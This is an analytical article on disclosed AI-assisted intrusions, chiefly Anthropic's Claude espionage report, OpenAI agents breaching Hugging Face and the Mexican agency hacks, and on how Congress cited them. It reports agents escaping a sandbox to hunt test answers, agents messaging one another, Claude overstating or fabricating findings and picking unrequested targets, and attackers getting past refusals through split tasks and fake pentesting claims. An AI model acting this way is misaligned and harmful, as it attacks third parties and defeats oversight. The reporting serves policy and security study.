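# Disclosed AI-assisted intrusions and their use as evidence in AI legislation

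## What these reports are and how lawmakers use them

An AI-assisted intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system in which an AI model did a material part of the work, with or without a person directing it. Since 2025 AI developers, security firms and victims have published accounts, known as disclosures, of such intrusions. Many concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, running as agents. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Members of the United States Congress have cited these disclosures in letters to companies, hearing invitations and press releases for bills.

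Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group of users, which Anthropic judged to be working for the Chinese state, used the company's model, Claude, against roughly 30 organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported an intrusion by its own models. During an internal test of hacking skill, the models escaped their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to keep them away from real systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The espionage group had chosen its targets, but no person chose Hugging Face as a target. The models went there looking for the answers to their test.

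### Misuse and loss of control

Anthropic's case is one of misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. OpenAI's is one of loss of control, at least in the modest sense that a model took harmful or forbidden actions that no person directed and that its operator did not stop in time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI also missed a chance to intervene. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.

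How much of the work a model does is a separate matter from who directs it. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the espionage campaign, but the case is still misuse because human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps. People also contributed heavily to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had given its agents a hacking task without the safeguards in its public products to measure the most the models could do, but it had not assigned them a real company to attack.

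The difference matters to legislators partly because the remedies differ. A developer can respond to misuse by monitoring customers, banning accounts and training its models to refuse. Banning accounts does nothing about a test inside the developer's own network, which has to be controlled through containment and monitoring. The developer's position as a source also differs. Anthropic reported a crime committed by someone else, though it had an interest in how its safeguards looked, while OpenAI was the main source on events in which its own conduct was at issue.

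Some writers reserve "loss of control" for something much more serious. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to shape, applies the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face breach falls well short of that. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, and it described "real loss of control" as something that growing capability could allow. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill to make large developers keep the means to shut their systems down, defines a loss-of-control scenario differently, as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Whether a politician is right to call the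 breach a loss of control may therefore depend on the definition used.

### How an intrusion proceeds, and what an agent adds

Most intrusions go through similar stages, whether a person or an AI carries them out. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out which machines the target exposes to the internet, what software they run and where the weak points might be. The attacker then gets in through a flaw in that software or with a stolen password or key. The first machine rarely holds what the attacker wants, so the attacker moves through the network, using passwords and access keys collected from one machine to get into others and trying to gain an administrator's permissions. Finally, the attacker finds the valuable data and copies it out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes much the same sequence. The attacker used a malicious dataset to get into one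 processing machine, used stolen credentials to get into several internal clusters over a weekend, and reached a limited set of internal datasets.

An agent can work through these stages quickly and with little human involvement. Anthropic recorded peaks of several operations per second. Claude handled several targets at once and kept written notes on each, so that an operator could resume a campaign after a break. In Anthropic's illustration of one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. The agents that reached Hugging Face also left messages for one another in a shared software store inside OpenAI, so that each run could use what others had discovered.

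The attackers mostly used familiar kinds of techniques. Anthropic found that the spies relied on open-source testing tools rather than custom malware. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a security commentary on the Hugging Face breach, says the operator's speed and autonomy are new, "not the moves it makes". That fairly describes the stages of the breach, although OpenAI's agents did find several previously unknown flaws. Agents can also misreport their results. Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the spies had to check its results.

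Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no one had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from end to end. By July, Hugging Face had described an intrusion into its own systems as such an attack.

### Who holds the evidence

The evidence about an AI-assisted intrusion lies with several parties, and none of them normally sees all of it.

| Party | What it may hold | What it usually lacks |
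|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Prompts, transcripts and account records; for its own tests, the model's written reasoning as well | A view of the victim's network, and of any other company's model |
| Victim | System logs, and a list of the data and credentials that the attacker touched | The identity of the model and of whoever ran it |
| Security firm | Forensic records from its clients, and sometimes the contents of the attacker's own server | The developer's account records, and cases outside its clientele |
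| Government | Intelligence on hostile groups, and legal powers to demand records | Routine access to company logs, and freedom to publish what it knows |

For several days in July 2026, two companies each knew only part of what had happened in the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face used more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the timeline and extract indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as addresses and file signatures, that others can use to check whether the same attacker reached them. It could not identify the model. In its 16 July disclosure, it supposed that the attacker had used either a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In effect, it described a case of misuse, and its logs had not indicated otherwise.

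OpenAI had the agents' messages and reasoning but did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials it had found in its own investigation.

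Anthropic acknowledged a similar blind spot, writing that "we only have visibility into Claude usage". Its records did not cover what the spies did by hand or with another company's model. Outside experts can narrow such gaps, but only as far as the parties give them access. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of events, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated how the agents had behaved.

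### Five questions for every case

A disclosure can offer strong evidence on one point and none on another, so it helps to ask the same five questions about each. Did the intrusion happen? Who did it? How much of the work did the AI do? Would it have happened without the AI? How common are such intrusions?

The larger number in a report is often the number of targets, but only successful attempts count as intrusions. Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets and confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions". There is stronger evidence that the Hugging Face breach happened, because Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI came forward, and the two companies used different records.

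Attribution is the judgement of who was behind an intrusion, and analysts usually attach a level of confidence to it. When an intrusion involves AI, attribution has to cover the model as well as the people, and analysts can be more certain of one than the other. Anthropic could be certain that the model was Claude because the traffic ran through its own service, but it had to infer the link to the Chinese state. Hugging Face at first knew neither who was behind the intrusion nor which model they had used.

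The AI's share of the work is uncertain. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the tempo of operations, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It did not explain whether it was counting requests, hours or tasks, and it could not observe work that the spies did outside Claude. Bengio and colleagues report the figure as a share of "the effort involved in an intrusion", which is broader than tactical work. Any count by volume also gives little weight to human decisions, even though an operator's five-minute approval of what to steal can determine the outcome.

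In most misuse cases, it is unclear whether the intrusion would have happened without AI. A well-resourced state group with standard tools could presumably have used people to attack some of the same organisations, though more slowly and perhaps fewer at a time. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a rise in attacks proves little about AI, since better detection would produce the same rise. The Hugging Face breach would not have happened without the agents, because no person intended it. For that breach, it is more useful to compare the test as OpenAI ran it with the same test under ordinary safeguards. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT. It also judged that its current monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.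 These are the company's own retrospective measurements, but they are directly relevant to what a law might require.

Disclosures are weakest as evidence of how often AI-assisted intrusions happen. The malware library Malpedia lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, but these cover only what one company noticed and chose to publish, and there is no total to compare them with. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines leave no trace with any developer, so a developer that looks hard and publishes often may appear to have the worst problem.

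### How a report enters lawmaking

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Published incidents appeal to policymakers facing this dilemma because they provide a date, a victim and a sequence of events, where before there were only forecasts.

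The quickest way for lawmakers to use a report is to write to the company. On 26 November 2025, 13 days after Anthropic published its report, three chairmen from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and asked him to testify. Their footnotes cite only two sources, Anthropic's report and a *Wall Street Journal* article of the same day. The chairmen included Anthropic's caveat about fabricated credentials. But they also adopted the company's assessment of its own safeguards, writing that the incident "demonstrates" what a state actor can do even when providers "maintain strong safeguards".

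A hearing brings a report to a wider audience. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited the same Anthropic document when it invited another company, Quantum Xchange, to the hearing on 17 December, which was to cover AI, quantum computing and cloud services. Witnesses at a hearing can add to a report or dispute it in public, whereas a closed briefing leaves no public record of what was said.

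Press releases for bills leave out the most detail. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's first statement. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) calls the danger "no longer theoretical" and attributes the incident to a single model, GPT 5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also named a more capable unreleased model, and by August it was attributing most of the activity to an internal research model. News coverage departed further from OpenAI's account. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) calls the event "ChatGPT's automated attack", although the agents were running in an internal evaluation, not in the consumer chatbot.

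Drafters can cite an incident in a bill's findings, which set out the facts that justify the law, or use it to shape the definitions, which determine what events the law covers. The posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act has no findings section and mentions no specific incident. It does define a "covered incident", which a developer would have to report within 15 days and which could lead to a government order to shut a system down. Legislators can also use an incident to argue for an amendment to a bill already under consideration, which saves the sponsor the work of advancing a separate bill.

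Unlike all of these, an inquiry can produce evidence as well as use it. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a Senate subcommittee's plan to investigate the breach. He asked the company 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, as LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

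A citation in any of these forms is evidence that a report was used politically, but it does not prove that the report caused the bill. TechRadar's *Powerful AI systems can go rogue, behave in extremely dangerous ways* says the Hugging Face breach "prompted the introduction" of the AI Kill Switch Act, and *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a press account that Lieu's office reposted, says the sponsors acted "in light of" OpenAI's admission. But the posted draft is dated 13 July. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that this was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight before OpenAI admitted its part. The bill, H.R. 9917, was introduced on 23 July, according to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives. The breach may have influenced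 that date, and it gave the sponsors their leading example, but the public disclosures came too late to inspire the draft.

On 6 August, Lieu argued that further unauthorised hacks by AI models made it urgent to pass the same bill within the year, in an interview his office posted as *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Not every AI bill from that period stemmed from an intrusion. LaCasse relays a report, from unnamed sources, that a bipartisan Senate bill under negotiation in September was prompted mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction.

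## Anthropic's report of a Chinese espionage campaign run with Claude

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account on 13 November, as a 13-page report and a shorter post. It called the group behind the campaign GTG-1002, a label from its own numbering of groups that abuse AI. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic did not name any of them, including the handful that the group broke into.

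Anthropic's August 2025 threat report had covered an earlier group, GTG-2002, whose activity Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform* lists as a human-directed attack. Anthropic used the phrase "vibe hacking" for its findings from that period. The attacker entered networks through compromised VPNs, which staff use to connect from outside, and people continued to direct the work. Anthropic presented GTG-1002 as an escalation because people intervened much less often, even though the campaign was larger. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described a steady progression in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In March 2025, attackers were still copying and pasting from a chatbot to build malware. Once Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent, they used it to write scripts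 faster. Klein called the September campaign the most autonomous misuse his team had seen.

### How the group used Claude

The group built a program that used Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the program divided the attack into small jobs, gave each to a separate instance of Claude and tracked the results. Claude operated scanners, password crackers and web browsers through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software.

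Dividing the work also helped the group get around Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. Listing the services on a server or checking whether a password works is routine in legitimate security testing, and no single instance received the whole plan. The operators also falsely claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, wrote in sworn testimony in December 2025 that the group had spread its jobs over many accounts and sent its traffic through a network that hid its origin. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

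Anthropic gives an example of a break-in through a flaw called server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider make a target's server send requests on the outsider's behalf. Claude scanned the target, found the flaw and wrote code to exploit it. It then tested the code by checking for a "callback", a signal from the target's server to a machine that the attackers controlled. A person then read Claude's report and approved the exploitation, after which Claude entered the network and looked for internal services. If the example is accurate, Claude had already run attack code against the target before anyone approved the attack.

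In a second example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details and password hashes (scrambled passwords), and created a hidden account for later use. It downloaded the results and sorted them by their intelligence value. A person then reviewed the findings and approved what the group would finally take. Anthropic places the download before this approval too, but does not specify whether the "local system" that received the data belonged to the victim or the attackers. Anthropic also found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

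Claude's errors slowed the group somewhat, but Anthropic's accounts differ on how common they were. The full report says Claude "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally fabricated data. The summary post says it made false claims only occasionally. Graham testified that the models "frequently hallucinated", meaning they made up information. None of the three gives an error rate, so readers cannot work out how much time the operators lost to checking.

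An automated detection system led Anthropic staff to investigate within two weeks of the first attack the company could confirm. They then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as they identified them. Some accounts could therefore have stayed open for more than three weeks.

### What the 80 to 90 percent figure measures

Anthropic and others have used its best-known number to measure different things. The full report says Claude did 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work", while people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". The summary post described the first figure as a share of "the campaign". Graham told the House that it was a share of the work that had previously required humans, and in his written statement he applied it to the campaign's tasks. Paul, Weiss's law firm memo *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*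 attributes 80 to 90 percent "of the operation" to Claude. Tactical work excludes strategy, so the same percentage can describe the whole campaign only if strategy took almost no effort.

The two illustrations give enough detail to compare Claude's work with the person's by time or by number of steps. In the database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. In the break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic lists 14 steps for Claude in the break-in and nine in the theft, and two for the person in each.

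Anthropic said humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. It mentioned "thousands" of requests at the peak but gave no total. The table below assumes 2,000 requests and six decisions, and any number of requests in the thousands would give much the same share.

Decisions are harder to count. People chose the target, approved the exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take, and they could have ended the attack at any of these four points. But Claude also affected the result by choosing which flaw to pursue and which credentials to try on which systems, and by judging which accounts had high privileges and which data had value. Whether to count those as decisions too is a matter of judgement.

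| What one counts | Claude | People | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to Claude and human decisions (assumed totals) | 2,000 | 6 | Over 99% |
| Working time in the two illustrations | 3 to 10 hours | 7 to 30 minutes | 95 to 96% |
| Steps listed in the two illustrations | 23 | 4 | 85% |
| All choices that affected the result | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Decisions to start or continue | 0 | 4 | 0% |

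Only the count of steps falls within Anthropic's range. This result fits Graham's written reference to tasks, but the match could be an accident of how Anthropic laid out its examples.

All five counts leave out the work of building the program that ran Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human work. If two engineers each spent 40 hours on it and the group entered five organisations, each successful intrusion would account for 16 hours of engineering. If the intrusion then took the longest times in Anthropic's illustrations, Claude would have done 10 of the 26.5 hours of work, or 38 percent. The group could reuse the program, so the human share would fall with each new victim. The percentages for a one-off attack and a long campaign could therefore be very different even if Claude behaved identically in both.

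Graham also gave Congress what he called a preliminary estimate that Claude let one operator do the work of a ten-person team. Klein had given CyberScoop much the same number. This kind of estimate is more useful to legislators because it concerns what the attackers gained from AI, but the support for it is thin. Graham followed it with the example of the 80 to 90 percent figure, which is about how the work was divided and doesn't establish how many people the group would otherwise have needed.

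The answer also depends on what software those ten people would have had. Soon after publication, Jen Easterly, a former director of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling", CyberScoop reported. Scanners and password crackers automated much of this work long before language models existed. An attacker who already used them would gain less from Claude than one who worked by hand.

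Anthropic treated the speed of the operation as proof of autonomy. Its summary post first claimed thousands of requests per second. On 14 November the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is lower by a factor of hundreds or more. A person could not type requests at the corrected rate, but an ordinary script could send them, so the rate does not show how much Claude decided. Transcripts in which Claude chose what to do next after an unexpected result would be better evidence of autonomy, but Anthropic published none.

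### Doubts about the evidence and Anthropic's replies

Many security researchers complained that they could not use or check the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise and said the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

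Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, and did not want to release them publicly. Graham later testified that the recipients included other frontier AI developers. This answers part of the complaint, since recipients could search their own systems for the group. But a hospital or small company that did not receive the indicators had no way to run that search, and independent researchers could not use them to test Anthropic's account.

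Anthropic notified the affected organisations but did not name them publicly, so outsiders cannot compare a victim's logs with Anthropic's records, as they can for the Hugging Face breach. It may have had good reasons for withholding the names, since victims of espionage often prefer to avoid publicity and a list could reveal what investigators know. The lack of detail also made it easier to overstate the damage. CyberScoop's article opens by saying Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organisations, when most of the attempts had failed.

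The report gave no grounds for blaming the Chinese state, but Klein gave some to CyberScoop within days. He said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham repeated most of this to Congress and added that the operators took lunch breaks. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

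Office hours point to a time zone that several countries share, and a careful attacker could imitate them. A pause for a national holiday is more specific. Overlapping infrastructure is the most informative of the grounds Klein named, but outsiders cannot assess it because Anthropic has not said what overlapped with what.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting to hack with AI agents would more sensibly build something in-house, because a large American developer was likely to notice it. She suggested that the group might have wanted attention, as a message to Washington. Graham told Congress that the group used an American model because American models were the best available. Both accounts are guesses about motive, and neither is strong evidence against the attribution, since spies have often accepted some risk of discovery in return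 for better tools.

Anthropic's wording on attribution has varied too. The full report stated as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group conducted the operation, while the summary post made that attribution "with high confidence". Graham also expressed high confidence but named the Chinese Communist Party as the sponsor. Piracy Monitor dates the full report to 17 November, four days after its first release, which suggests Anthropic reissued it.

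Anthropic largely agreed with critics who said the attackers used ordinary tools. It had already acknowledged this in its report, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. The company argued that combining common tools well had become easier. Independent work makes this plausible. According to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework around a public version of ChatGPT earlier in 2025 and automated large parts of a ransomware attack. This shows that such an operation was feasible, but not that GTG-1002 carried one out as described.

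Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the report's message, since it sells Claude to security teams and the report urges them to adopt AI for defence. A story in which only advanced AI can keep up with advanced AI helps Anthropic sell its product. However, Anthropic also disclosed unflattering details. Attackers had used a cover story and divided tasks to get Claude to attack real organisations, and Claude had then invented results. A company interested only in advertising would probably have left that out. The commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the report's emphasis than to doubt that the campaign happened.

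Disagreement about how autonomous the operation was went beyond the security industry. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports both alarm and scepticism among the experts it consulted. Much of this dispute is about the word "autonomous". Klein himself described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic", which is close to what many sceptics argued.

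### The report in Congress

The first political reaction came on the day of publication, when Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, warned about the dangers of unregulated AI and called for tougher rules, according to Common Dreams. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that seek rules to hold back their competitors. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that LeCun accused such companies of using questionable studies to bring in rules that would disadvantage open models.

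LeCun's reply addressed Anthropic's motives, not the evidence for the intrusions. He had an interest of his own, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing models openly. Anthropic's report called for more sharing of threat information, better detection and stronger safety controls. It did not ask for a law or discuss open-weight models. Murphy also inferred a lot from a single campaign with a handful of successful intrusions. The campaign shows that a developer's safeguards can fail, but not which regulation would have prevented the failure.

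The House Committee on Homeland Security sent a letter to Dario Amodei, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) first reported. In places the letter follows Anthropic's account closely. It limits Claude's share to the "tactical workload" and mentions the decisions that people kept for themselves. But Anthropic described the campaign as "what we believe is" the first documented case of its kind, while the chairmen wrote that the company had "concluded" that it was. Ten of the letter's twelve footnotes read only "Id at 1", so a reader cannot tell which page, or even which of the two cited sources, supports a given sentence.

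The chairmen wrote that the incident "illustrates" how attackers could direct similar techniques at large cloud environments or carry them out inside one. Anthropic had not described an attack on a cloud provider, so this was the committee's extrapolation, though the concern may be reasonable.

Two subcommittees held the hearing on 17 December. Amodei did not appear, and Graham testified for Anthropic alongside witnesses from Google, Quantum XChange and a venture capital firm. According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, members focused on the Anthropic report.

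Several statements at the hearing went beyond what Anthropic had established. Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the subcommittees, said the attack showed that hackers could now run complex campaigns "with little to no human interaction". He made nearly the same claim in his prepared text. Graham's written statement for the same hearing contradicts this claim, saying that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator at various decision points". Human operators chose the targets and gave the approvals that Claude asked for before moving on.

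Michael Coates, the venture capitalist, wrote that the attackers had struck "multiple targets across the United States". Anthropic's report did not place the targets there, and Graham described them as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well be American. But if Graham's description is complete, the attackers targeted no American government agency, which matters for a committee on US security.

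Graham also had to correct a more basic misunderstanding by telling members that the group had misused Claude against other organisations, and that nobody had compromised Claude's code or broken into Anthropic. The title of the Piracy Monitor article, which describes Anthropic's AI as under attack, suggests why he thought this necessary.

Members and witnesses drew a wide range of policies from the same case:

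- Shri Thanedar, the senior Democrat on Brecheen's subcommittee, wanted a ten-year extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share data about threats. It was due to expire the following month.
- Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, also supported a long extension. He cited Anthropic's report before criticising staff losses at the federal cybersecurity agency.
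- Graham asked for government testing of models, stronger channels for sharing threat information, and more effort to get AI tools to defenders. He also argued for keeping advanced chips out of China.

The campaign most directly supports the case for protecting information sharing, because no single party held all the evidence and the victims needed a warning.

The case for testing is weaker. Graham testified that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, was already testing Claude models before release under voluntary agreements. Testing can show what a model can do, but it did not stop a determined customer from misusing Claude later. Chip controls are even less relevant to the campaign. As Graham acknowledged, the group used an American model on American infrastructure, so a shortage of Chinese chips would not have stopped it. He argued that with enough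 chips, China could in the future train its own models for such attacks, and no American company would be in a position to notice. The campaign is not evidence for this prediction, though it may be true.

The hearing improved the public evidence by putting the grounds for attribution, the time to detection and the limits of the campaign into a sworn statement. Anthropic's post and Klein's interviews had carried no legal penalty for error. The hearing did not immediately lead to a specific law. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* reports that Andy Ogles, who chaired the other subcommittee, suggested that his subcommittee could form a working group with industry.

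### Later evidence

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, calls the 2025 operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". Its introduction uses "suspected" for state-sponsored groups throughout, so the change from "high confidence" could reflect house style rather than reduced certainty.

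Anthropic's larger claim was that this way of working had spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals, and that anyone could download public frameworks that reproduced much of it. In 2025 the company had predicted that less experienced and less well-funded groups could soon run such attacks. The new cases support that prediction, although Anthropic also reported those cases.

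In one case, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations. They probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. They used a lead agent to divide the work among many others, much as GTG-1002 had done, and stored target lists and stolen credentials between sessions so that they could resume a campaign where it had stopped. In another case, a French-speaking activist working alone accessed Claude with stolen keys and used it against European political parties and media. The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign management platform.

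These cases also weaken one of the arguments made in 2025 for attributing the campaign to a state. The original report stressed that GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally coordinated, and Graham cited its "sophisticated obfuscation infrastructure". By September 2026, Anthropic was warning that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation. If two students and their associates can run a campaign against fifty organisations, a campaign against thirty does not require state backing. The overlap with known Chinese groups would still point to the state, but Anthropic has not published the details.

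The division of labour between people and AI had changed less than the range of attackers. In most of the operations in the 2026 report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack directly, while people set the targets and reviewed what was stolen, a role close to the one they had in GTG-1002. In one criminal operation, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. This description is more informative than a percentage alone because it specifies the task, the time and the result.

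Anthropic had also changed how it reported. The 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for several groups, such as the internet addresses attackers connected from, which addresses part of Beaumont's criticism. For one Russian group, it cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on the same method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel wifi, so a second company with different records had described part of the same activity. The 2025 report cites no such outside findings.

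The victims that Anthropic notified, the authorities it worked with or the companies that received its indicators could confirm its account of GTG-1002. The House letter and the members' opening statements at the hearing cite none of these parties and rely on Anthropic's account and press coverage of it. Anthropic has described the campaign consistently and gave part of that description under oath, which is good reason to believe that the intrusions took place. Its figures for Claude's share of the work and the size of the team that Claude replaced are still estimates by Anthropic, which held the records.

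## Misuse reports from outside the AI companies

In two cases that became public in February 2026, outsiders could examine much more evidence than for GTG-1002, because the attackers had left their working files on publicly accessible servers. Such files were the basis for accounts by Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, of intrusions into Mexican government agencies and by Amazon of a campaign against firewalls in more than 55 countries.

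Outside firms also make mistakes. In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The code turned out to be a university research project.

### The intrusions into Mexican government agencies

Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to watch hackers online when they found publicly available evidence of recent attacks, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The evidence included long conversations in which someone asked Claude, in Spanish, to help break into Mexican government systems. Gambit announced its findings on 25 February 2026 and published a detailed report in April.

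Gambit said the attacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records, civil registry files and government employees' credentials. It named eight victims, including the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and four state governments. Later accounts of Gambit's work give different numbers of victims. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) reports ten government agencies and a financial institution. *USMCA in the age of AI* (Miranda, 2026), which quotes Gambit's full report, lists the tax authority and at least eight other government institutions.

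The best-known figure, 195 million taxpayer records, is hard to interpret. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records cannot each belong to a different living person. Sources also describe the figure differently. Claims Journal reported stolen documents "related to" that many records, Miranda said the breach exposed the records, and SC Media said the attackers stole them. The attacker had Claude build a web application that looked up taxpayers on request, and such a tool could give access to every record without the need to copy them all. If all 150 gigabytes of stolen data had been taxpayer records, each would have averaged under 800 bytes, or a little over a hundred words of plain text. That would be enough for a name, an address and some identity numbers, but the stolen data also included other files.

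The attacker sought Claude's help by claiming to work for a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws in an organisation's systems. Claude objected when told to delete logs and command history, pointing out that legitimate testers document their actions. According to Miranda, the attacker stopped arguing and, three minutes later, asked Claude to save a penetration-testing guide in a file of standing instructions. After that, Claude complied with most requests but still refused some.

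Claude went on to run thousands of commands on government networks. Paganini reports that the attacker sent over 1,000 prompts. If both counts are right, Claude ran several commands per prompt. This ratio measures autonomy better than the speed of requests does, because it compares the model's activity with the person's, though it shares the usual weakness of counts by volume.

Gambit asked Dragos, a firm that specialises in the security of industrial systems, to help investigate the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for exploring networks, collecting passwords and moving between machines, and revised it whenever something failed. It also developed a tool for controlling compromised machines remotely, which went from a basic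 version to one that Dragos considered production-grade within two days. Dragos found no new techniques, but judged that AI had reduced days or weeks of programming to hours.

The attacker had shown no prior interest in the equipment that runs the water system. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server that linked it to the industrial side, recognised what the server was for and judged it a valuable target. It then researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems. This episode is better evidence of Claude's autonomy than a percentage would be, because the model identified a kind of target the attacker had not asked for.

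Claude also wrote a script that produced fraudulent tax certificates with real taxpayers' data, but the attacker could not forge the digital seal, so a cryptographic check would expose the fakes. Miranda quotes a request for "a Python or something like that" as a sign of the attacker's poor technical literacy, though she also credits the attacker with intermediate knowledge of cybersecurity.

Gambit called the intrusions "a hybrid, human-directed operation". Trend Micro, another security firm, put more emphasis on the AI. It described two campaigns against governments and financial organisations in Latin America as among the first it had observed in which AI agents carried out attacks from initial access to data theft. One of these campaigns appears to be the Mexican one that Gambit described. The two firms' descriptions are compatible, since an agent can carry out every stage of an attack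 while a person decides what it should do next.

### Who confirmed the Mexican intrusions

Anthropic confirmed an important part of Gambit's account. It investigated the claims, banned the accounts involved and acknowledged that the attacker had eventually got past Claude's safeguards. The company would have had little reason to admit this if its records had contradicted Gambit.

OpenAI's response is harder to reconcile with the files. Gambit said the attacker had asked ChatGPT how to move through networks and how likely detection was. OpenAI confirmed the attacker had tried to misuse its models and said the models had refused. But Dragos found that OpenAI's GPT models had processed data collected during the intrusion and produced structured output in Spanish. Both accounts could be true if the models refused openly malicious requests but accepted others that looked like ordinary data analysis.

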